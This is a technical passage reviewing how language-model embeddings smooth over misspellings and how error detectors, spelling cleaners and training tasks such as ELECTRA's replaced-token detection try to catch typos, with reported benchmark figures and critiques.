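where the $n$ are random other words. The score $s(m,e)$ is the dot product of the correct word's vector with the sum of the misspelling's letter-string vectors. A score of 3 with the correct word costs 0.05 and a score of −3 costs 3.05, so training pulls the misspelling towards its correction and away from other words. The misspellings came from a program that imitated the corrections people had made to their own searches on Facebook.

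With the new vectors, "smallest" was among the three nearest neighbours of "samallest". In a test on 5,910 real misspellings, the correct word appeared nearby more often as $\alpha$ rose. On correctly spelt words, performance got worse on analogies about meaning, such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to Germany".

The smoothing was also far from complete. Edizel and colleagues trained a program on correct text to label words by part of speech. It scored 94 out of 100 on correct text and 30 on text in which every word was misspelt. With the new vectors, it scored between 29 and 33 on the misspelt text, depending on $\alpha$. If the misspellings had landed very close to their correct forms, the program should have labelled both texts about equally well. The new vectors helped more when a tenth of the words in the training text were misspelt, raising the score on misspelt text from 65.7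 to 68.9 at the best setting.

*Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek, 2022) applies the idea to BERT. LOVE misspells a word, for example changing "misspelling" to "mispelling", and trains a small network to compute a vector for the misspelled form from its letters and pieces. A contrastive loss pulls this vector towards BERT's input vector for the intact word and pushes it away from other words, including look-alikes such as "dispelling". Whenever BERT's tokenizer splits a word, LOVE replaces the vectors of the pieces with its single vector before the first layer.

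The look-alikes matter because a one-letter difference can mean either a misspelling or a different word. In a version of LOVE built on fastText vectors, leaving the look-alikes out of training lowered accuracy on film reviews from 81.4% to 78.6%.

One typo per sentence cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 91.5% to 77.2%. Adding LOVE raised it to 81.4%, recovering about 30% of the loss, and didn't change accuracy on clean reviews. When the task was finding names in news stories, LOVE lowered the score on clean text from 91.2 to 89.9 and helped only once about half the words had typos.

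### Letters as the input

*CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) keeps BERT's twelve layers but replaces its table of token vectors with a network that reads letters. Each letter gets a vector of 16 numbers. Filters that respond to particular letter patterns slide over the word in windows of one to seven letters, and the network keeps each filter's strongest response. Further layers turn these responses into the usual 768 numbers. A typo affects only the windows that contain it, so many filters respond as before. Every word gets exactly one vector, however rare or misspelt it is.

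El Boukkouri and colleagues compared CharacterBERT with a BERT model that they trained in the same way, testing whether each could tell if one sentence about a patient follows from another. CharacterBERT was less than one point ahead on clean text and about five points ahead when 40% of the test words were misspelt. When they added misspellings to the training data, both models handled misspelt text better and CharacterBERT stayed ahead. Pretraining CharacterBERT took 55 hours, compared with 26.5 for BERT.

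*CANINE* (Clark, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) reads characters instead of words or tokens. It uses eight fixed formulas to convert each character's Unicode number into eight row numbers, looks up a short vector for each, and joins the eight vectors into one. Two characters may share a row, but they are very unlikely to share all eight, so the model can handle any script without a vocabulary.

Text has about four times as many characters as tokens, so running a transformer directly on characters would be much slower. CANINE first lets neighbouring characters exchange information within blocks of 128, then merges every four positions into one, so that 2,048 characters become 512 vectors. After twelve layers, it combines the results with the earlier character vectors to produce one vector per character. Using the earlier vectors should help preserve information about misspellings in the output.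 CANINE skips this combining step for tasks that classify a whole text.

In an experiment by Tao and colleagues, CANINE coped better with wrong letters than three word-piece models did. The noise only replaced letters, so the other letters kept their positions. CANINE might cope less well with a missing letter, which shifts every later letter by one position and so changes which groups of four letters the model merges.

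In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) adapted mT5, Google's multilingual text-to-text model, to read bytes, the units in which computers store text (one per English letter). They tried to change the model as little as possible. The vocabulary shrank to 256 byte values and a few special symbols, and they made the encoder, which reads the input, three times as deep as the decoder, which writes the output.

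An mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average. Attention compares every position with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, and byte input needs about 17 times as many. With the same number of training steps, ByT5 also read only about a quarter as much text as mT5. It still matched mT5 on most tasks, and Xue and colleagues report that it is significantly more robust to noise. On questions about tweets, whose language is often messy, the smallest ByT5 scored 65.7 against 54.4 for the smallest mT5, but the gap between the largest versions was only 1.2 points.

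Byte input alone seems to help less. In TokSuite, where the models differed only in their tokenizers, the byte-level model handled letter errors in English only slightly better than average. ByT5's robustness may come partly from its deeper encoder or its training task, neither of which the TokSuite model shared.

### Letters or practice?

*CharBERT* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2020) separates the effect of reading letters from the effect of training on typos better than the other papers do. It keeps BERT's word pieces and adds a second channel, in which a small recurrent network reads the whole input letter by letter. The two channels exchange information after every layer. For the letter channel's own training task, Ma and colleagues corrupted 15% of the words by dropping, adding or swapping letters, and the channel had to predict the original words.

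They then tested variants of the model on deciding whether a paragraph answers a question, with about half the words misspelt:

| Model | Reads letters | Trained on misspellings | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no | no | 90.7 | 63.4 |
| BERT with further training | no | yes | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| CharBERT without the typo task | yes | no | 91.4 | 68.3 |
| CharBERT | yes | yes | 91.7 | 80.1 |

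On misspelt text, giving the model access to letters added 5 points, training it on misspellings added 12, and doing both added 17. The test typos were of the same kinds as those in training, plus slips to a neighbouring key, so the gain from training on misspellings may be smaller on people's real errors.

Ma and colleagues also measured how far the vectors moved when they misspelt words in news text. The vectors moved furthest in CharBERT, the most robust model, although the researchers had expected it to have the most stable ones. Converted to cosines, their figures are 0.88 for BERT, 0.92 for BERT with further training and 0.80 for CharBERT. The difference between BERT and CharBERT came from the misspelt words, since the vectors of correctly spelt words moved about equally in both models.

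These cosines need some caution because there is no baseline for unrelated words. If CharBERT's vectors are more spread out in general, a cosine of 0.80 may mean a smaller change than it seems to. Ma and colleagues also used only the vector of each word's first piece. But the result makes sense given how the models were trained. CharBERT's typo task scores only whether the network predicts the right word. The vector for "thnik" must contain enough information to identify "think", but the loss doesn't penalise it for also encoding the misspelling. LOVE and Misspelling Oblivious Embeddings do penalise this, because their losses directly compare the vectors of the misspelled and correct words.

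CharBERT is an exception to the rule that these methods smooth over spelling errors more, because it became better at handling misspelt words without bringing their vectors closer to those of the correct spellings.

### Tokens built from letters and positions

Kronecker embeddings, from May 2026, keep the ordinary tokenizer and change only the first step inside the network. Normally each token has its own learned vector, with no built-in connection to its spelling. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, computes the vector from the token's bytes $b_1,\dots,b_L$:

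$$\kappa(b)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}\sum_{p=1}^{L} c_{b_p}\otimes u_p$$

Here $c_{b_p}$ is a list of 256 numbers with a 1 at the value of the byte in position $p$ and zeros elsewhere, and $u_p$ is a list of 32 numbers with a 1 at position $p$ and zeros elsewhere. The product $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives 8,192 slots, one for each combination of byte and position. The word "separate" sets eight of them to 1, including "s in first place" and "e in second place". A single learned matrix then maps the 8,192 numbers to a vector as wide as the network.

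Before that conversion, the cosine between two tokens is the number of letters they share in the same positions, divided by the square root of the product of their lengths. "Separate" and "seperate" share seven of eight letters, so their cosine is 0.88. "Compute" and "commute" share six of seven and get 0.86, although they are different words, which Shravan lists as a limitation. Deleting the first letter of "receive" shifts all the others, so no letters match and the cosine is 0.

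These figures assume that the misspelling is a single token, but the tokenizer usually splits it. Shravan's small models use GPT-2's tokenizer, which cuts "contelders" into four pieces. By the formula, the first piece, "cont", has a cosine of 0.63 with "contenders", but the other three have 0. Character positions restart at one in each piece, so much of the similarity between the two spellings is lost before the first layer. The method can encode an unknown word as one token, which would avoid the problem, but the spelling test did not do this.

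For that test, Shravan compared two GPT-2 models of about 124 million parameters, one with Kronecker embeddings and one with ordinary embeddings, on 110 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed by one typo, such as "capitla" for "capital".

| | Ordinary embeddings | Kronecker embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token unchanged by the typo | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Average cosine between clean and misspelt prompts | 0.857 | 0.879 |
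| Average change in the predictions (KL divergence) | 0.86 | 0.79 |

All the differences favour Kronecker embeddings, but they are small. In the first row, the difference is 61 prompts against 52. Shravan tested only one training run of each model, so repeating the training with other random starting values could shrink or erase the gap. The cosines compare the last vector of each prompt, not the vectors of the misspelt words, so they measure how much of the misspelling's effect reaches the end of the prompt. The Kronecker model had also learned its training text slightly better, which may explain some of its advantage.

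Samples of generated text suggest that the Kronecker model also preserves misspellings. After a prompt with "nueral netwrok", it wrote "netwok" and "netwro", while the ordinary model changed the subject. It also repeated the invented word "kronekticus", which the ordinary model dropped. A few samples are weak evidence, but they fit the CharBERT result, in which handling errors better did not require removing them.

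Shravan did not compare the method with other models that read bytes, so the paper doesn't show whether a tokenizer with letter-based vectors handles typos as well as a model without a tokenizer. One such model, the Byte Latent Transformer (2024), groups bytes into patches of varying length and, according to Shravan, matches token-based models at large scale.

### Denoising a finished embedding

One can also leave the language model alone and repair its output. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, took averaged BERT vectors for whole sentences and trained a small network to compress them from 768 numbers to 128. A contrastive loss pulls the compressed vectors of a sentence and its damaged copy together. A second network tries to rebuild the clean sentence's BERT vector from the compressed one, and the reconstruction loss is

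$$\frac{1}{768}\lVert \hat z_{\text{damaged}}-z_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2+\frac{1}{768}\lVert \hat z_{\text{clean}}-z_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z$ is the rebuilt vector. The left term asks for the vector the sentence would have had without the damage, which is smoothing in its purest form. The right term keeps the network from losing too much about sentences that were fine to begin with.

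CDAE was trained on sentences in which 70% of the content words had been replaced with synonyms, deleted or blanked out. The damage did not include letter errors. With 90% of the content words deleted, the average cosine between a sentence and its damaged copy was 0.73 for CDAE and 0.53 for plain BERT. CDAE also picked out the right original among 3,000 sentences 47% of the time, compared with about 13% for the best competitor, SimCSE. With light damage, all the models did about equally well.

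Picking out the original is the better measure, because a network can raise every cosine by moving all its vectors closer together. But a sentence without nine tenths of its content words has lost most of its meaning, so it isn't obvious that its vector should stay the same. Heydari and colleagues did not test whether the new vectors work better in practice. The theory of contrastive training predicts little benefit for misspellings, because the training pairs never differ in spelling. Even training on misspelt pairs improved BERT only modestly in the experiment by Tao and colleagues.

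### Cleaning the text first

Another approach corrects the text before the language model reads it, so the model needs no retraining. However, the corrector may also change words that were right. In the question test by Ma and colleagues, adding a spelling corrector raised BERT's score on misspelt text from 63.4 to 76.1 but lowered its score on clean text from 90.7 to 84.0. Chen and colleagues saw a smaller loss on film reviews, 0.5 to 2 points.

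Nguyen and Chen (2023), in *FiRo*, describe this as a balance between robustness and fidelity and measure both. They take a clean text, make ten copies with more and more typos, and run the cleaner on all of them. If $Z$ is the resulting set of outputs,

$$\text{Robustness}=\frac{|Z|+1-|\text{uniq}(Z)|}{|Z|},$$

where $\text{uniq}(Z)$ contains each distinct output once. Eleven identical outputs give 1, and eleven outputs in three different versions give 9/11, or 0.82. Fidelity is the average share of words in the outputs that match the clean text. Both are necessary, because a cleaner that turned every text into "the the the" would have perfect robustness and almost no fidelity.

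FiRo represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the average of the letters between, so scrambling the inner letters doesn't change the representation. It mixes in a little of the neighboring words' representations, then chooses among the dictionary words at most one edit away from the input. That leaves fewer than 100 candidates out of 100,000, so a typo can't move the output very far.

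| Cleaner | Fidelity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Encoding | 0.678 | 0.931 |
| Neural spelling corrector that blanks out unknown words | 0.863 | 0.811 |
| FiRo | 0.910 | 0.962 |

Robust Encoding groups similar-looking words and replaces every word in a group with the same word, whatever the context. Its version of a news item about quiz host Alex Trebek begins "alex think, heart of jeopardy!". FiRo does better on both measures, but it still gets about one word in eleven wrong.

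No cleaner can be perfect, because some typos produce real words. Nguyen and Chen give the example "Tom testified against John. Tom refused to turn on his friend." The sentences contradict each other, but if a typo changes the second "Tom" to "Tim", the contradiction disappears and nothing in the text shows the error.

### Does extra smoothing hide errors from a detector?

The gains above are in classification, question answering and finding the right neighbour. None of these papers runs an error detector on its vectors. The cosines in *CharBERT* come closest, but they measure how far misspellings move the vectors, not whether the vectors of misspelled and clean text can be told apart.

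The missing test is to insert ordinary misspellings into normal text, keep the detector fixed, and compare its AUROC and AUPRC on vectors from plain BERT and from the modified models. LOVE would probably make a nearest-neighbour detector worse, because it gives a misspelling roughly the starting vector of the correct word, and the memory bank of normal text is likely to contain that word. CharBERT could improve the detector, since its vectors for misspelt words moved further than BERT's. But they might have moved towards rare words, in which case the detector would gain nothing.

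CharacterBERT would be worth including because it gives every word a single vector. If a detector like SIM still found gibberish easily with it, the number of word pieces could not explain the detector's success.

A detector can't find spelling errors in text that has already been cleaned, but comparing the text before and after cleaning gives a list of suspected errors. Nguyen and Chen tested FiRo, which had learned only from artificial typos, on 53,154 English text samples with typos that people had made on GitHub, a site for sharing program code. About 51% of its corrections were right, and it fixed 46% of the typos, compared with 31% and 30% for the better of two older correctors. A program can also keep both versions of a text, using the cleaned one for search and the original for finding errors, so that smoothing in the search vectors doesn't affect error detection.

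## Detectors and training tasks designed to notice errors

Qian and colleagues designed their detector, DiFA, to find errors that embeddings may smooth over. They divide anomalies into two types. Form-structural anomalies include misspellings, repeated words, odd punctuation and local grammar errors. Semantic anomalies are well-formed words that don't fit the meaning of the surrounding text. DiFA scores every word separately for each type, then combines the scores.

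### How DiFA scores a word

The form score starts from 16 numbers. Ten come from the word's characters alone, including its length, its shares of digits, capitals and punctuation marks, how often characters repeat, how many are distinct, and their entropy, which measures how evenly the characters are spread. For the other six, DiFA compares BERT's vector for the word with the vectors of the two words on either side, using the cosine, the Euclidean distance, the ratio of the vectors' lengths and similar measures. In "the the result", every string is ordinary, but the doubled "the" should give unusual values for these six numbers.

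DiFA then fits a Gaussian to the 16 numbers of every word in the normal training text. A new word's form score is its Mahalanobis distance from the average, so a deviation counts for more on numbers that vary little among normal words. If digits make up 1% of a normal word's characters on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, then "gr8t", at 25%, is almost five standard deviations above the average on that number.

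The semantic score uses only BERT's vectors. An encoder and a decoder learn to rebuild the vectors of normal documents. Such a network can become so good that it rebuilds abnormal words too, so Qian and colleagues add a smaller decoder, the student, which learns to imitate the original decoder, the teacher, on normal text. On abnormal text the student should imitate badly. For a word with the vector $h$, and versions $\hat h^T$ and $\hat h^S$ rebuilt by the teacher and the student, the score is

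$$s_{\text{sem}}=d(\hat h^T,h)+d(\hat h^S,\hat h^T),$$

where $d$ adds the squared Euclidean distance to a weighted $1-\cos$.

The form score and the semantic score have different scales, so DiFA converts both to rarity. It counts how many of the $R$ normal training words scored at least as high as the new word. If that number is $N$,

$$p=\frac{1+N}{1+R},\qquad e=-\log p.$$

With 9,999 normal words, a word that only nine of them match or exceed has a $p$ of 0.001 and a rarity $e$ of 6.9. A word in the middle of the range has a rarity of 0.69. Finally, DiFA fuses the two rarities:

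$$s=\alpha\,e_{\text{sem}}+(1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{form}}+\beta\sqrt{e_{\text{sem}}\,e_{\text{form}}}.$$

A small network sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both between 0 and 1, for each word. These weights can change a word's score considerably. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a word with a form rarity of 6.9 and a semantic rarity of 0.69 scores 7.4 if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 2.4 if $\alpha$ is 0.9. Qian and colleagues train the network on artificial errors instead of real ones, which they make from normal text by mutating a word's letters, replacing its vector, or doing both.

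For whole documents, another small network weights four summaries of the word scores. DiFA's document AUROC was 0.907 on gibberish, compared with 0.586 for TokenCore. It was 0.978 compared with 0.959 on reviews, and 0.731 compared with 0.655 on grammar.

### What each score contributes

Qian and colleagues also tested each score alone on the three datasets from the TokenCore paper. These are the word-level AUROCs, with AUPRC in brackets:

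| Score | Gibberish in messages | Negative words in reviews | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic only | 0.986 (0.260) | 0.908 (0.248) | 0.575 (0.034) |
| Form only | 0.950 (0.130) | 0.789 (0.388) | 0.944 (0.251) |
| Both, fused | 0.992 (0.458) | 0.891 (0.468) | 0.874 (0.116) |

The semantic score, which uses only plain BERT vectors, nearly solves gibberish detection. This weakens the case for adding a form score, at least for this kind of error, although the number of word pieces could explain part of the result, as it could for SIM. Adding the form score still raises the AUPRC on gibberish from 0.26 to 0.46, so nearly half the flags are correct instead of about a quarter.

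Grammar looks like the best case for separate evidence, since the form score reaches 0.944 where the semantic score is close to chance. But a wrong "is" has the same letters as a right one, so the ten string statistics can't distinguish them. The six context numbers, which DiFA computes from BERT's vectors, could. If the high form score comes mostly from those numbers, BERT had kept a trace of the grammar errors in how a word's vector relates to its neighbours' vectors. Or the wrong words may happen to have unusual letters. In one of the paper's examples, DiFA gives its highest score to "issues" in "a social issues", and half the letters of "issues" are s's. Separate scores for the string statistics and the context numbers would settle this, but Qian and colleagues report only the combination.

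Fusion makes the grammar result worse. AUROC falls from 0.944 to 0.874, and AUPRC falls by more than half, though the exact figures are uncertain because the test has only about thirty wrong words. A plausible cause is that the network that sets the weights receives only quantities derived from the two rarities, not the word itself, and its artificial training errors include no grammar mistakes. It therefore can't learn that the semantic score is nearly useless for such mistakes.

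On reviews, the form score has a higher AUPRC than the semantic score (0.388 against 0.248), even though negative words are supposed to be the semantic anomalies. This adds to the suspicion that complaints in that dataset contain more surface errors than normal reviews.

### Why "recieve" looks normal

Qian and colleagues give "recieve" and "gr8t" as examples of corrupted forms that string statistics can reflect. This is true of "gr8t", because one of its four characters is a digit, but not of "recieve". It has the same letters as "receive" in a different order, and all eight kinds of string statistic that Qian and colleagues name are identical for the two spellings. Both have seven letters, five of them distinct, with three e's, no doubled letters, digits or capitals, and an entropy of 2.13 bits.

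Replacing a letter usually changes a word's letter statistics, but not in a way that makes the word look abnormal. The misspelling "contelders" has nine distinct letters and "contenders" has eight, but "university" also has ten letters, nine of them distinct.

DiFA might still catch "recieve" through its context numbers or its semantic score, but both depend on BERT's vectors, and the string statistics were meant to supply information those vectors lack.

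A detector that works from letters has to take their order into account to catch "recieve". Frequencies of three-letter sequences would not be enough, because all five in "recieve" occur in common words: "record", "special", "science", "believe" and "even". The detector could catch the error from the four-letter sequence "ciev", which hardly ever occurs in correct English.

A dictionary check is a simpler detector, and Brooks, Haubold and colleagues (2024) note in *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* that it can flag the garbled words that text-scanning software produces. But it also flags names and slang missing from the dictionary, which would be a nuisance in text messages, and it misses typos that produce real words. Perspell, a Persian spelling corrector described in *Automatic Real-word Error Correction in Persian Text* (2024), therefore uses a dictionary only for misspellings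 that aren't words. For real-word typos, it uses lists of easily confused words and the probabilities of word pairs.

The learned fusion has a similar gap. Its training errors are artificial mutations, and the gibberish in its test is also artificial, so the 0.992 is weak evidence of how well it handles the misspellings people make.

### Scoring words by their probability

A detector can also use a language model's predictions instead of its vectors. The detector hides a word, and the model predicts it from the rest of the sentence. Smoothing can't conceal a misspelling in the hidden word, because that word isn't in the model's input. For the gap in "I ___ your parcel yesterday", a model might give "received" a probability of 40% and "recieved" less than one in a million. The method should therefore be good at detecting misspellings, and it can also catch wrong words that are correctly spelt.

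*A framework for anomaly detection using language modeling* (Nourbakhsh and Bang, 2019) proposes using language models to find errors in transcripts of companies' earnings calls. In one example, a chief executive announces that "now" investments will be made in Asia, and the transcription software turns "now" into "no". The paper notes that the method's main weakness is that a model may treat an executive's name, or the name of a newly acquired company, as an error if it has never seen that name before. A low probability shows that a word is unexpected but not why, as *How is BERT surprised?* (Li and colleagues) observes.

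Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, try to separate the unlikely from the strange. Every hand in a game of bridge is extremely improbable, yet no hand is surprising, because all the alternatives are just as improbable. In the same way, any name is unlikely in "I was born in ..., a small village", whereas in "I was born in New ... City" anything but "York" is odd. Their measure adds up how much more probable the alternatives were than the word that occurred:

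$$\xi(p_i)=\sum_j \max(0,\;p_j-p_i).$$

Suppose the model spreads its prediction evenly over 1,000 village names, giving each a probability of 0.001. These names all have an oddballness of 0. But a village name that wasn't in the training data might have a probability of one in a million, and its oddballness would be 1,000 × (0.001 − 0.000001), or 0.999. The measure doesn't flag a low-probability word when no other word is more likely, but it still flags unfamiliar names as errors.

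Graliński and colleagues tested it on essays by learners of English. They scored the detectors by F0.5, which combines precision and recall and gives more weight to precision (100 is perfect):

| Model | Flagging improbable words | Flagging odd words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 37.7 | 39.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 38.9 | 40.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 36.9 | 38.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 33.4 | 35.8 |
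| GPT-2 XL and RoBERTa Large together | 39.3 | 43.2 |

Oddballness raised every model's score by one to four points. In a separate test with Mistral on Czech, German, Italian, Swedish and English, it raised scores by one to five points. The much larger Mistral did worse than the smallest GPT-2 on the essays, perhaps because a better model gives clumsy but correct phrases a lower probability. All these scores are far below the 57 and 73 of BERT and ELECTRA detectors trained on labelled errors. The essays contain mistakes of every kind, so the scores don't measure how well the method finds misspellings.

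A more direct way to tell typos from rare words is to check whether a similar spelling would fit much better. Brooks and colleagues use a ratio of this kind that Cowen-Breen and colleagues proposed in 2023:

$$T=\frac{\max_{w}\,p(w\mid\text{context})}{p(w_i\mid\text{context})}$$

Here $w_i$ is the word in the text, and $w$ ranges over all words at most one letter edit away from it. If "contenders" has a probability of 0.2 in some sentence and "contelders" has a probability of one in ten million, the ratio is two million. An unfamiliar surname may be just as improbable, but if no similar word fits better, its ratio is near 1.

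Even this method could miss "recieve". It counts each replaced, inserted or deleted letter as one edit, so swapping two letters takes two edits, which puts "receive" out of range. The nearest common word, "relieve", is one edit away but wouldn't fit most sentences. Counting a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit would solve the problem.

### Training a model to notice replaced words

Replaced-token detection, the training task that Clark and colleagues introduced with ELECTRA, makes noticing errors the goal of training. The main network, or discriminator, estimates for every token the probability that it is original and not a substitute from the small helper model, or generator:

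$$D(x,t)=\text{sigmoid}(w^{\top}h_t).$$

$h_t$ is the last-layer vector of token $t$, and $w$ is a learned direction. Training therefore separates the vectors of replaced tokens from those of original tokens along the single direction $w$.

However, the model learns to detect whole tokens that almost fit the context, not the fragments a typo produces. Misspellings already in the training text count as original, so the task trains the model to accept common ones.

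Brooks and colleagues tested the idea on real errors in the works of Michael Psellos, an eleventh-century Byzantine author. They trained BERT, T5 and ELECTRA models from scratch on about 120 million words of premodern Greek, keeping data and computing power as equal as possible. None of the models saw labelled errors. For BERT and T5 they used probability ratios, for ELECTRA the discriminator's output, and they also asked GPT-4 to rate words after a few examples. These are the AUROCs of the best detector of each kind:

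| Model | Digitisation errors | Printing errors | Copyists' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| BERT | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| T5 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

ELECTRA did best on all three kinds of error, and its lead was largest on digitisation errors, which are probably the closest to ordinary typos. Copyists' errors were hardest for every model, because errors that survived for centuries tend to make sense.

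The comparison somewhat favours ELECTRA. To find enough errors, Brooks and colleagues used BERT's probability ratio to select the 1,000 most suspicious words, of which an expert confirmed 217 as errors and rejected 546. Apart from 237 random words, nearly all the test words therefore had a high ratio, which left little room for the ratio to separate errors from correct words.

The gain in detection comes with weaker sentence embeddings. In *Are ELECTRA's Sentence Embeddings Beyond Repair?*, Rep, Dukić and Šnajder (2024) trained ELECTRA and BERT on human similarity ratings, taking the sentence vector from a different layer each time. BERT's rank correlation with the ratings roughly rose with every layer, while ELECTRA's rose up to the ninth layer and then dropped by 11 points over the last three. ELECTRA's best version by validation score, cut off after the third layer, reached 75.3, against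 82.7 for BERT. ELECTRA's generator, which learns by masked language modelling, scored 82.6 with less than a third of BERT's parameters. Networks with random starting values showed no such difference, so Rep and colleagues attribute it to the training task.

A model trained to notice wrong tokens became worse at comparing meanings. The smoothing claim implies the same trade-off in the opposite direction. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the last layer having to give only one yes-or-no answer per token, so it can discard which token it is and what surrounds it.

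Their remedy, published in November 2026, keeps replaced-token detection and adds a second task. For each token, they choose a random window of 3 to 12 tokens around it and train the network to reconstruct the original token from the final vectors at the two ends of the window, even where the text contains a replacement. Detection requires a token's own vector to show whether the token fits, and reconstruction requires nearby vectors to contain information about the original token.

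Their English model, with 31 million parameters, scored 86.0 on GLUE, ahead of two similar-sized models at 83.5 and 84.6. It matched both on MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests. Earlier encoders trained on replaced-token detection had done far worse than BERT on embedding tests, so this result shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable. It is unclear whether the new model's vectors reveal misspellings, because its training replacements are still whole tokens.

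### Sentence embeddings that record edits

For sentence embeddings, Chuang, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *DiffCSE*, combined similarity training with replaced-token detection. They kept the contrastive loss of unsupervised SimCSE, which treats two passes of the same sentence as a match. They then blanked out up to 30% of the sentence's tokens and had a fixed small model fill the gaps. A discriminator received the edited sentence together with the embedding $h$ of the original, and had to mark the replaced tokens. The total loss is

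$$L=L_{\text{contrast}}+\lambda L_{\text{RTD}},\qquad \lambda=0.005.$$

The discriminator has access to the original sentence only through $h$, so training pushes $h$ to encode enough of the wording for the discriminator to detect the edits.

The average rank correlation with human similarity ratings over seven test sets rose from 76.3 for SimCSE to 78.5 with the detection task added. On a validation set, dropping the contrastive loss cut the score from 84.6 to 54.5, so the detection task can't replace similarity training. Replacing tokens scored 84.5, compared with 82.2 for inserting them and 82.6 for deleting them.

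In DiffCSE, a task that rewards attention to wording improved the comparison of meanings, whereas replaced-token detection alone damaged it in ELECTRA. But the training doesn't teach the embedding to mark errors. The embedding $h$ represents the unedited sentence, and the discriminator, which Chuang and colleagues discard after training, detects the changes. If the original sentence contains "recieved", the task rewards $h$ for recording that string, just as it would for any other word. A search program could benefit from that, but a detector with no clean copy of the sentence would still have to work out that "recieved" is wrong.

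Chuang and colleagues evaluated DiffCSE on similarity and classification tasks but did not test error detection. *D2CSE* (2023) follows the same approach, cuts the number of trained parameters to about 1%, and also measures success by similarity ratings.

### Combining several embedding models

If models differ in what they smooth over, a detector could use several at once. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, January 2026) does this with a detector called MCA². Each embedding model gets its own autoencoder, trained on normal texts. A contrastive loss pulls together the compressed vectors that different models produce for the same text. The anomaly score rises when an autoencoder rebuilds a text badly or when the models' compressed vectors for it don't match. A small network sets each model's weight.

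Comparing embeddings from different models could, in principle, expose a typo that moves one model's vector and leaves another's nearly unchanged. The published tests don't show whether it does, because MCA² scores whole documents, and its ten datasets cover news topics, film reviews, spam, fake news and offensive language.

It had the best AUROC on nine of them. On email spam, it reached 0.990, only slightly above the 0.983 of a single OpenAI embedding model with the LUNAR detector. A set of three OpenAI models beat a mixture of BERT, Llama, Qwen and one OpenAI model on nine of the ten datasets, which weakens the idea that encoders with different training would make up for each other's weaknesses. Removing the network that weighs the models lowered AUROC by at most half a point on the four datasets where Liu and colleagues tested this.

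The exception was text-message spam, where MCA² reached 0.887 and DATE, the network that trains from scratch partly on replaced-token detection, reached 0.967. The best combination of a detector with BERT's or OpenAI's embeddings scored 0.743. A model trained to notice replaced words thus clearly beat detectors that rely on general-purpose embeddings, although spam is not the same as misspelling. DATE also trains on each dataset's own normal messages, which may matter as much as the training task, and it did no better than chance on film reviews.
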